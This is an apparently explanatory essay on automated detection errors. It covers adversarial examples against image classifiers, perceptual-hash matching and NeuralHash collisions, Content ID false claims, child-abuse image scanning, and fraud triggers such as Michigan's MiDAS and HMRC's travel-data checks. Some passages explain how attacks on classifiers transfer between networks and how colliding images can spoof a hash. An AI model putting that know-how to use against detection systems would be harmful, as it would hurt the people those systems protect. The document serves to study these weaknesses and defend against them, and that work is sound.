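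Nobody arranged these clues deliberately, so the resulting errors are misses and collateral matches. Testing the network at a hospital that contributed no training data may reveal these errors before patients depend on it. A larger test set from the training hospitals would not, because it would contain the same clues.

### Tiny changes that fool an image classifier

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. The attack works much like padding a spam message. A neural network's last step typically adds up weighted features and compares the totals, and small shifts in many pixels can combine to change the result.

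Many researchers had treated these failures as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often come from real patterns in the data. They write a feature as a function *f*(x) of the image and the correct label as *y*, which is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

> average of y × f(x) > 0

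It is *robust* if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change, δ, to each image:

> average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

A feature can help a network classify images accurately even if a small change to the image would make that feature misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such a fragile pattern as readily as a visible ear or tail.

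Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "deer" might still look exactly like a cat to a person. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Nothing visible in the training pictures could have taught it the right classes, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

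One version of the experiment was particularly demanding because every class had a fixed wrong label. If all the cats were labeled "deer", a network that had learned from their visible shape would call real cats deer. The new network was much more accurate than such a network would be, so it must have relied heavily on the fragile patterns.

An attack designed for one network often works on another because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. An attacker can practise on a similar network of their own without ever querying the real system, so keeping a classifier secret gives limited protection.

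*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns count as real features, given that researchers had extracted them from networks trained on labelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that some adversarial examples might have causes other than these patterns.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the experiment and then separated two kinds of attack. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting point. If an altered picture also changed the other networks' answers, the attack had probably relied on a pattern in the data, but if it changed only the original network's answer, the attack had relied on a quirk of that network.

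Adversarial pictures that exploit one network's quirks are easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues made pictures that fooled one network but not closely related networks, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them. The network then classified about 86% correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false class about 95% of the time. Quirks accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the adversarial changes were very small, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for many adversarial examples but not all.

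The best-known defence is *adversarial training*. For each training picture, the software searches for the small change that does the most harm, and the network learns from the altered picture. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, a network trained this way classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ilyas and colleagues hoped that removing fragile patterns from the training pictures would let ordinary training produce a robust network. Under the same attack, a network trained that way classified only 2.0% correctly, apparently because some fragile patterns remained.

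Deliberate attacks thus remain an unsolved problem in 2026, even for classifiers that sort small pictures into ten classes. Larger networks with more training data do better than 61.6%, but they still fail on many pictures that people classify easily. The protection covers only changes of roughly the size used in training, and it failed in Crawford and colleagues' tests once the attacker could make larger ones. Real attackers don't have to stay within that limit, and a spammer can rewrite an entire message as long as it still sells the product.

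## Automated takedowns by content matching

Many takedown systems look only for copies of files that somebody has already judged, unlike a spam filter, which has to judge new messages. A video platform looks for copies of a film, and a photo service looks for pictures that investigators have confirmed show child abuse. As *Do You See What I See?* (2022) points out, this only works if the operator knows in advance what it wants to find.

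The simplest method finds exact copies by comparing *cryptographic hashes*, short codes that change completely if even one bit of a file changes. False matches practically never happen, but the method misses a photo that somebody has saved in another format. Photos often change format as people share them, sometimes because the sharing service converts them. Platforms therefore also use *perceptual hashes*, which are computed from an image, sound or video and change little when someone slightly alters the file.

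### From a picture to 256 bits

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the standard perceptual hash for finding child abuse images, but Microsoft restricts access to it, so outsiders have published few tests. PDQ is easier to study. Facebook, now Meta, released it in August 2019 so that other companies could use it and share their lists of codes, as it announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). It works roughly as follows:

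1. The software shrinks the picture to a small grid of brightness values, which removes the colour and the fine detail.
2. It describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to narrower stripes, and keeps the values for 256 of the coarsest patterns.
3. It writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a 256-bit code.
4. It compares this code with each code on a list and counts the bits that differ. This count is the *Hamming distance*. The short codes 10110100 and 10010101, for instance, have a distance of 2.
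5. If the distance to any listed code is at or below a threshold, the system treats the picture as a match and blocks, removes or reports it.

PDQ produces an unreliable code for a picture with very little detail, such as a blank wall. It also produces a quality score so that an operator can ignore such pictures.

In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ for the Australian Federal Police with a threshold of 30. Meta's documentation gives 31, according to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026). The difference hardly matters, because a PDQ code normally has as many ones as zeros, and the distance between two such codes is always even.

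The Australian test used 225,887 images from real investigations. After a change of format, 99.96% of them still matched the original, and in about 95% of cases the code was identical. When the researchers pasted a large, opaque logo into a corner, PDQ missed just over half of the images. It also performed poorly after changes to the layout, such as cropping, which its designers had not built it to withstand. An operator can compute extra codes for altered versions of each picture, but Dalins and colleagues found that the operator would also have to raise the threshold to nearly 60, making false matches more likely.

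Matching can catch copies of a video on a large scale, as it did after the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The gunman broadcast the attack live, and Facebook said that it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 got past the upload check. Facebook also counted more than 800 visually distinct versions, because people had edited or re-filmed the video, some of them to evade detection.

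### Why random codes give the wrong error rate

A 256-bit code sounds long enough to rule out accidents. If every bit were a fair coin toss, two codes would differ in 128 places on average, and the chance of a distance of 30 or less would be:

> P(distance ≤ 30) = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 30)] / 2^256 ≈ 1 / 10^38

Here C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. At that rate, a platform that compared a billion uploads a day with a list of a billion codes would get its first false match after about 10^20 days.

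McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million photos. On average, the PDQ codes differed in half their bits, as the coin-toss model predicts, and the distances varied only slightly more than the model predicts. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which the model makes all but impossible. McKeown and Buchanan had removed exact duplicates but not near-copies, so these may have been two versions of the same photo. Even so, the example shows why the average distance is a poor guide to the rare close pairs that cause matches.

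Unrelated pictures can also have similar codes because they share a layout, as passport photos do. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were disproportionately 0 or 1 within one kind of image, and that mixing several kinds together mostly hid this. McKeown and Buchanan saw a stronger effect when they put the same black border around every picture. The average share of bits that differed between unrelated pictures fell from 49% to 33% with an older method called Blockhash, but only from 50% to 48% with PDQ.

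The error rate therefore has to be measured on real images, ideally the kind the system will check. Published false-positive rates for perceptual hashes range from one in 1,000 to three in 100 million, according to *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023). Its example is WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. At that volume, the lowest rate would produce about 135 false matches a day and the highest about 4.5 million. Whether 135 is a lot depends on how many true matches there are, as the precision formula shows.

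### The right file in a lawful use

A better hash can reduce the number of false matches, but it can't help when the match is correct and the uploader was allowed to use the file. A film clip produces much the same hash whether the uploader is a pirate, a critic quoting ten seconds of the film or a broadcaster with a licence. A match is therefore strong evidence that the clip comes from the film, but very little evidence that the use is unlawful.

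YouTube's Content ID is the largest system of this kind. Rights holders supply reference recordings, and YouTube compares every upload with them. The rights holder chooses in advance whether to block a matching video, track its audience, or leave it up and collect the advertising money.

*Takedowns over classical composers highlight problems of automated content filtering* (Cox, 2018) describes how Content ID flagged a public-domain video by NASA. News channels had included the video in their broadcasts and uploaded them, and the system matched NASA's video to that news footage. The system correctly identified the same images, but the channels did not own them.

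In the United States, *fair use* allows people to copy parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that Content ID discourages such uses. A court deciding whether a use is fair looks at its purpose, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Software can measure the amount copied, but the purpose and market effect depend mostly on facts outside the file.

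Context matters even more for violent footage. A clip of the Christchurch attack may be propaganda on one account and part of a news report on another. Videos of killings can also be evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on execution videos posted on social media. In 2020, Human Rights Watch said that 11% of the online material its reports had cited as evidence of abuses had disappeared. Uploaders may have deleted some of it themselves, so the figure does not measure wrongful takedowns.

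For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. They report that it flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They describe the technology as advanced, but blame the false flags largely on "copyright trolls", who claim works they have no right to. They attribute uneven enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use the system, which favour major record labels over independent ones. Content ID also failed to allow for works that are under copyright in one country and free to use in another.

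The first 45% figure is a false-positive rate for the material the researchers chose. It doesn't mean that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrong, because most claims may concern commercial music that is under copyright.

### What a low dispute rate leaves out

YouTube's copyright transparency report for 2025 gives a much more favourable impression. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. That comes to about 8.7 million overturned claims, or 0.35% of the total.

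The 0.35% is not an error rate, because many people with a good case never dispute a claim. In more than 90% of cases, the rights holder leaves the video up and takes the advertising money, so someone who earns nothing from a holiday video has little reason to object. The procedure may also put people off, since the claimant reviews the dispute first and has 30 days to do so, as YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains. An uploader who keeps contesting the claim may face a formal removal request and a penalty against the channel.

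Suppose that every dispute an uploader won concerned a wrong claim. The true share of wrong claims then depends on how many of them uploaders bothered to fight:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute and win | Share of all claims that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 35% |

YouTube's figures are compatible with every row. The share of disputes that uploaders win is no better as a measure, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to dispute a claim. That share may also include some valid claims, because uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or does not answer in time (Google, *Transparency Report*, second half of 2023). A record company may well let a valid claim lapse if it is worth only a few cents.

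People object more often when they have more to lose. Copyright owners can also ask YouTube to take down a video through a web form, and uploaders appealed against 9.9% of those removals in 2025, almost 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Part of the difference may be that the form attracts more bad claims. To find out how accurate the claims are, someone would have to check who owned the rights in a random sample of them, including undisputed ones.

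### Claiming someone else's work

A false owner can make Content ID act against the wrong person, without altering any video, by registering someone else's song as a reference recording. The system will then match the real musician's uploads. This is spoofing through the profile, much like corrupting a spam filter's training data. In 2021, US prosecutors charged two men with falsely claiming more than 50,000 songs through a company called MediaMuv and collecting over $23 million in royalties. Both pleaded guilty.

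YouTube tries to prevent false ownership claims by limiting access to Content ID. TorrentFreak reports that 7,626 rights holders could use it in 2025, while 295,531 filed requests through the web form, which is open to anyone. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's removal requests to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other tools. Google's examples are a person posing as a celebrity or a large company, and a creator trying to remove a competitor's video. Restricting access did not stop MediaMuv, which got into Content ID through an approved intermediary.

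Reviewers can only count the false claims they recognise. In October 2026, the company Media Nov Records claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reports that YouTube removed the recording. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), the company used its own automated takedown tool, and YouTube penalised Shokin's channel and rejected both her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media, saying the video had no views, although it had 125,000.

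Neither account establishes whether the company knew that the claim was false. This was spoofing if it did, or a collateral match if its tool made a mistake. The song was in the public domain, but a musician can own the rights to a new recording of an old song, so YouTube needed to know who had made this one. Shokin had posted it five years earlier and Media Nov was only a year old, so the dates alone should have raised doubts.

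### Different pictures with the same NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a 96-bit code for each photo with a neural network called NeuralHash. Within two weeks, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others had used it to produce a patch of grey noise with the same code as a photo of a dog.

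Some collisions occurred without an attacker. The software company Roboflow searched a standard collection of about 1.4 million images and found two pairs of plainly different photos with identical codes. If the codes were random, the chance of even one collision in a collection that size would be about one in 10^17. The observed rate was still very low, at two in about a trillion possible pairs.

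Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that the company would learn nothing about an account until around 30 photos had matched. Its servers would then compare those photos with the list again using a different hash, and a human reviewer would look at whatever still matched before Apple reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

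The requirement for 30 matches protects well against accidental matches. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million ordinary photos. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 photos would average 0.0003 false matches, so 30 would be practically impossible unless the errors clustered, as they might in an album of very similar pictures.

The 30-match threshold protects less well against spoofing, because someone who can make one colliding picture can make 30 and send them all to the same victim. Stopping such an attack depends on the second hash and the reviewer. McKeown and Buchanan mention earlier research in which attacks on neural-network hashes worked poorly on conventional ones, and vice versa, so a second hash of a different type should stop many fakes. A reviewer would easily recognise grey noise as harmless.

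McKeown and Buchanan tested six methods, and NeuralHash was the best at recognising pictures after everyday edits. A hash can therefore resist simple evasion well and still be open to spoofing. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 after objections from privacy groups and security researchers, so nobody knows how well its extra checks would have worked. Many of these critics worried more about governments adding other material to the list than about collisions.

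### Known abuse images and new ones

Matching against a list of known images can't detect new ones, so some companies use classifiers trained to estimate whether a picture shows child abuse. Classifiers can lead police to a child who is still in danger, whereas a match often concerns a picture that has been in circulation for years. But the 2023 review of content moderation found evidence that classifiers typically have higher false-positive rates than perceptual hashes, though it called for more work on the best classifiers.

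Both kinds of scanning find a lot of material. US companies must report child abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, containing 62.9 million images, videos and other files. Many of the files are copies, so these totals don't measure the number of victims or offenders.

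Germany's federal police, the BKA, received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered about 106,000 of them relevant under criminal law. Without scanning, the police would probably never have heard of most of those cases. Each of the other 48% of reports also exposed somebody's private files or messages to the authorities. Not all of these were matching errors, since some may have concerned material that is legal in Germany.

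Matching known images also means investigators don't have to look at the copies that software recognises. Dalins and colleagues conservatively estimate that Australian police unnecessarily see such material again hundreds of thousands of times a year, and describe the harm this does to staff.

A classifier can correctly detect what a picture shows and still fail, as in a case that the New York Times reported in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's online storage, where a classifier flagged them. A human reviewer agreed, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. He lost his email, phone number and years of family photos. The police obtained his data with a search warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred,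 but the investigator then had trouble contacting him to tell him. Google still refused to restore the account.

No list of known images could have contained these photos, so a perceptual hash would almost certainly not have flagged them. The classifier correctly detected a naked child, but the photos were innocent because a nurse had requested them, which neither the software nor the reviewer could tell from the images. A second reviewer with the same information might not have changed the result. Google could have corrected the mistake once it had the father's explanation and the outcome of the police investigation. The newspaper noted that NCMEC's count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021 included this boy, so the false alarm also became part of the evidence that scanning works.

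In July 2025, the BBC reported similar errors at Instagram, which had banned people after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC about bans by Instagram's owner, Meta. Meta restored several accounts after reporters raised them with its press office, which suggests that the ordinary appeal process had failed those users. Meta did not explain what triggered the bans, so it is unclear whether a hash match, a classifier or something else caused them. An error rate also cannot be calculated from the complaints.

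### What companies may scan in the European Union

European law treats private messages as confidential, so companies need an exemption to scan them. A temporary exemption expired in April 2026. In July, the European Parliament agreed to fast-track a replacement (Lekander, 2026, *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning rules*). The new regulation, adopted later that month, lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028, but it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

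Negotiators are still working on a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's original 2022 proposal would have covered encrypted messages too, but *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that the negotiators have provisionally removed them. At the end of November, they had not yet settled whether companies may look only for known material or also for new images and *grooming*, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. They also disagreed about whether scanning should be limited to specific targets and need a judge's approval. Their next meeting is on 8 December 2026.

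Limiting scanning to known images would avoid most errors like the one in San Francisco, but companies would then miss new abuse until somebody found it another way. Requiring a judge's approval would reduce the number of innocent people scanned, which neither a better hash nor a better classifier can do. If the judge chose the targets well, more of the matches would also be correct.

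## Fraud and benefit triggers

Fraud usually depends on facts that no database holds, such as whether the person using a card owns it, or whether someone misreported their wages on purpose. Banks and benefit agencies look instead for patterns in their records of payments, wages, addresses and travel. Those patterns can show that something is unusual or inconsistent, but fraud still has to be inferred, and a wrong inference can cause people to lose their income.

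### Scores and what they trigger

Payment and benefit systems score records in three main ways, and many combine them:

- *Hand-written rules*: an analyst writes a condition, such as a card paying in shops in two countries within an hour. Staff can explain every match, but a thief who learns the rule can stay outside it.
- *Anomaly scores*: software measures how far a payment departs from the customer's habits. If someone's purchases average £40 with a standard deviation of £20, a £200 purchase is eight standard deviations above the average. The method needs no examples of fraud. But it also flags a new sofa, and a thief who spends £40 at a time looks normal.
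- *Trained models*: a classifier learns from payments that staff or customers have labelled as honest or fraudulent, much as a spam filter learns from labelled mail. It can weigh hundreds of details together.

A high score may lead to a question, a block, a human review or an accusation, and the more harmful actions need stronger evidence. Suppose a missed fraud costs £200. Texting an honest customer to ask about a payment causes perhaps £1 worth of annoyance, so under the cutoff rule the text is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.5%. If blocking an honest payment does £20 of harm, the cutoff rises to about 9%. If a false accusation does £20,000 of harm, nobody should make one until the chance of fraud is above 99%.

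Card fraud is rare. The European Central Bank's *Report on card fraud in 2020 and 2021* (2023) found that fraud made up 0.028% of the value of 2021 payments made with cards issued in Europe's common payments area. A data set released by researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles contains 492 frauds among 284,807 card payments. A model that caught 90% of those frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest payments would flag about 440 frauds and 2,840 honest payments, a precision of 13%. Given the costs above, blocking every flagged payment would be worthwhile on average, but accusing the customers who made them would not.

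### What a blocked payment hides

A bank finds out about many of the frauds it misses because customers notice missing money and complain. It learns much less from the payments it blocks. The record shows only that a payment didn't go through, not whether it was fraudulent or legitimate, and an honest customer may just use another card instead of complaining.

Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments, and 150 customers convince it that theirs were genuine. The number of wrong blocks could be anywhere from 150 to 1,000. If the bank labels the other 850 as fraud and retrains its model on them, any genuine payments among them will be mislabeled in the training data. The bank could measure its errors by letting through a random 50 of the payments it would have blocked. If 30 of those proved genuine, about 600 of the 1,000 blocks were probably wrong, and the bank would have let through 20 fraudulent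 payments to find that out.

Human review leaves a similar gap. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, point out that investigators can check only a few alerts a day. The bank learns whether other payments were fraudulent later, mainly when a customer disputes one. The payments that investigators check are also unrepresentative, because the model selected them.

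Banks publish little about their wrong blocks. Public agencies have had to disclose more, mostly after auditors and courts became involved.

### Cash deposits just under $10,000

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and they add up a customer's smaller transactions on the same day. Someone with cash to hide can avoid a report by depositing it over several days in amounts such as $9,900. This is called *structuring*, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. The government has to show that the person knew about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid it.

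Criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service looked for runs of cash transactions just below the $10,000 reporting threshold. They could seize the money in civil proceedings without charging anyone. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined a random sample of these seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Of 235 sets of seizure documents, 89% listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days.

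The auditors could classify the money in 278 investigations. In 252 of them, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was funding it. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

How well the signature worked depends on the intended target. The auditors read interviews with 229 owners, of whom 141 knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping theirs under $10,000. By that measure, at least 62% probably met the legal definition of structuring. But the purpose of the seizures, according to the IRS manual, was to "disrupt and dismantle criminal enterprises", and only 26 of the 278 cases, or 9%, involved any other crime or money from one. Adding the 21 tax cases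 raises that to 17%.

Some of the remaining owners may have been hiding income. In 39 interviews, they said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government, for instance to avoid an audit. But the auditors found signs of a civil tax examination in only five of 301 cases, so the IRS seldom checked whether the owners whose money it seized owed tax.

Fifty-four other owners gave innocent explanations that the auditors considered realistic, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could carry, or withdrawals to buy stock. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation. Also, 29% of the seizure documents listed some transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports.

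Much of the damage came from seizing money before interviewing its owners. Investigators conducted 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure, so the judges who approved those warrants had not heard the owners' explanations. The IRS said it often had to act first because owners might move the money. Once the money was seized, few owners could afford a long legal fight. Only one in the sample took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. A car dealership that denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 seized. A gun dealer who had structured deposits to avoid an audit got back $450,000 of $500,000.

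In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, who headed the IRS's criminal investigators, still defended the earlier cases, writing that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. The auditors agreed that the law permitted the seizures but objected that they did not serve the programme's purpose.

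### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In about 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it turned a mismatch in the records into a debt:

1. MiDAS compared what employers said they had paid with what people had claimed. If the two did not fit, it sent the person a questionnaire.
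2. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If they did not, the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from someone who denied giving false information on purpose.
3. The system demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, MiDAS moved to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

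A mismatch is a reasonable reason to check a claim, but it is weak evidence of intent, which the court found MiDAS had no means of judging. The system instead relied heavily on people's failure to reply, much as the Patriot battery relied on the Tornado's failure to answer its IFF query. Someone may fail to answer a questionnaire because they are guilty, but also because they have moved house or stopped checking an old account. The new form did not warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud.

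Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014. She said she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. The agency found it had overpaid her by $7,095 and added a $28,380 penalty. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had her letters sent to an old address. She signed a settlement admitting fraud, but later said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. The signature detected an incorrect claim in her case, but it could not show whether she had meant to cheat.

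The agency could also create a mismatch itself. A consultant had advised it to spread wages evenly over a period if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Spreading the wages evenly gives $500 for every week of the quarter, so the person appears to have earned money in weeks when they had no work.

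An early state review overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated fraud findings (93%), according to the Associated Press (2017). The final review covered 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the computer had decided 40,195 of these cases and that the agency reversed 85% of the computer's decisions. Reviewers considered overpayment and fraud separately, so a person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money.

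The remaining cases suggest that automation was only part of the problem. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund $21M* reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 cases in total, which implies that it also reversed more than 40% of the 22,589 that the computer had not decided. Agency staff could follow the same decision rules as MiDAS, so a person's decision was not necessarily an independent judgement. The consultant had recommended that examiners review the computer's decisions, but any examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

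Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period had gone through an appeal. If the agency had treated the other 62,784 as correct because nobody contested them, it would have been wrong about 70% of the time. Some people did not learn of the accusation until the appeal deadline had passed. State audits provided other warnings. One found that the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). A second found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

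Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud, according to a later ruling in the Cahoo case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was making too many. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

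The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In 2022, the legislature set aside $20 million to settle a class action, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). The agency's supervisors later won on appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), where Chief Judge Sutton wrote that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The ruling settled the supervisors' liability but had no bearing on MiDAS's accuracy.

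A higher threshold for mismatches would have spared some people, but the large penalties came from a rule that treated a mismatch and an unanswered form as proof of intent. If the agency had used the same signature only to decide whom to call, most of these errors would have led to a conversation instead of a penalty.

### Families who seemed to have left Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the United Kingdom. A family that successfully claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years after a move abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes how HMRC tried to find such families by using the Home Office's records of air passengers. The signature was an apparent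 absence from the country for 12 weeks or more.

Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family with unused bookings whose child had a seizure before departure. The data also covered only flights, so a family who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. So did people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

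HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll data for signs that the claimant was still working for a British employer, and dropped the case if they found any. HMRC suspended payments to the other claimants and asked them for proof of residence. When it expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, and it considered the payroll check too difficult for temporary staff. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only later. Some families lost payments for children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

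The National Audit Office compared the results as of April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 34% | 37% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

HMRC suspended payments to 14,156 people whom it later cleared, or 59% of the total. According to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, an early letter from HMRC had put the number at only 3,673 because most enquiries were still open.

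The final figures are also inexact. HMRC began accepting confirmation by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible people through. It also stopped payments to parents who did not reply, so the 38% may include eligible families who missed the letter or could not gather the evidence.

Keeping the payroll check at the start would have spared about 5,300 people from suspension. Another 8,829 eligible people would still have lost their payments before anyone asked them a question, so the immediate suspension harmed more people than the missing check. The pilot also suspended people first. HMRC found 61% of them ineligible and took this as support for the approach, even though the other 39% were entitled to the money.

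HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, apologised and restored many payments automatically. It resumed enquiries in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week and later raised that to 100. It now checks payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Parents have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments.

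### People who adjust to the rule

Cheats and honest people both change their behaviour when they know what a system looks for. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game in which the designer moves first by choosing a rule, *f*. Each person then decides whether to change their features from x to x′. Let *f* be 1 if the system approves someone and 0 if it doesn't, let *G* be what approval is worth to them, and let *c* be the cost of the change. They change if:

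> G × [f(x′) − f(x)] > c(x, x′)

People can change how they look to the system without changing whether they deserve approval. Splitting a $12,000 cash deposit in two, for example, takes little more than a second trip to the bank, so a drug dealer will do it to avoid a report. Spammers make a similar trade-off when they pad their messages. A designer who expects such changes can compensate with a stricter rule. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the effort or money each change requires is known and follows a suitably simple formula.

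A stricter rule can also hurt honest people. Suppose a benefit is worth £500, and an agency approves anyone who sends enough documents. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 are entitled to it, but 100 of those have few papers because they rent informally or move often. The table shows who passes and what each person spends:

| Applicants | Cost of each extra document | Two required | Three required | Four required |
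|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 honest, with four documents | None needed | Pass, £0 | Pass, £0 | Pass, £0 |
| 100 honest, with one document | £200 | Pass, £200 | Pass, £400 | Give up |
| 60 casual cheats, with one document | £180 | Pass, £180 | Pass, £360 | Give up |
| 40 organised cheats, with one document | £50 | Pass, £50 | Pass, £100 | Pass, £150 |

Requiring a third document stops nobody and costs each honest person with few papers another £200. Requiring a fourth stops 60 cheats, who would have taken £30,000, but also deprives 100 entitled people of £50,000. The organised cheats still get through because they forge documents cheaply.

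The agency's figures would improve, because the fraudulent share of approved claims would fall from 10% to under 5%. People who give up may never complain, so the harm to them would be as hard to see as a bank's mistaken blocks. This is one way Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it) can mislead the designer too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured the burden qualified people bear to be accepted, and found that making a rule harder to game generally increases that burden.

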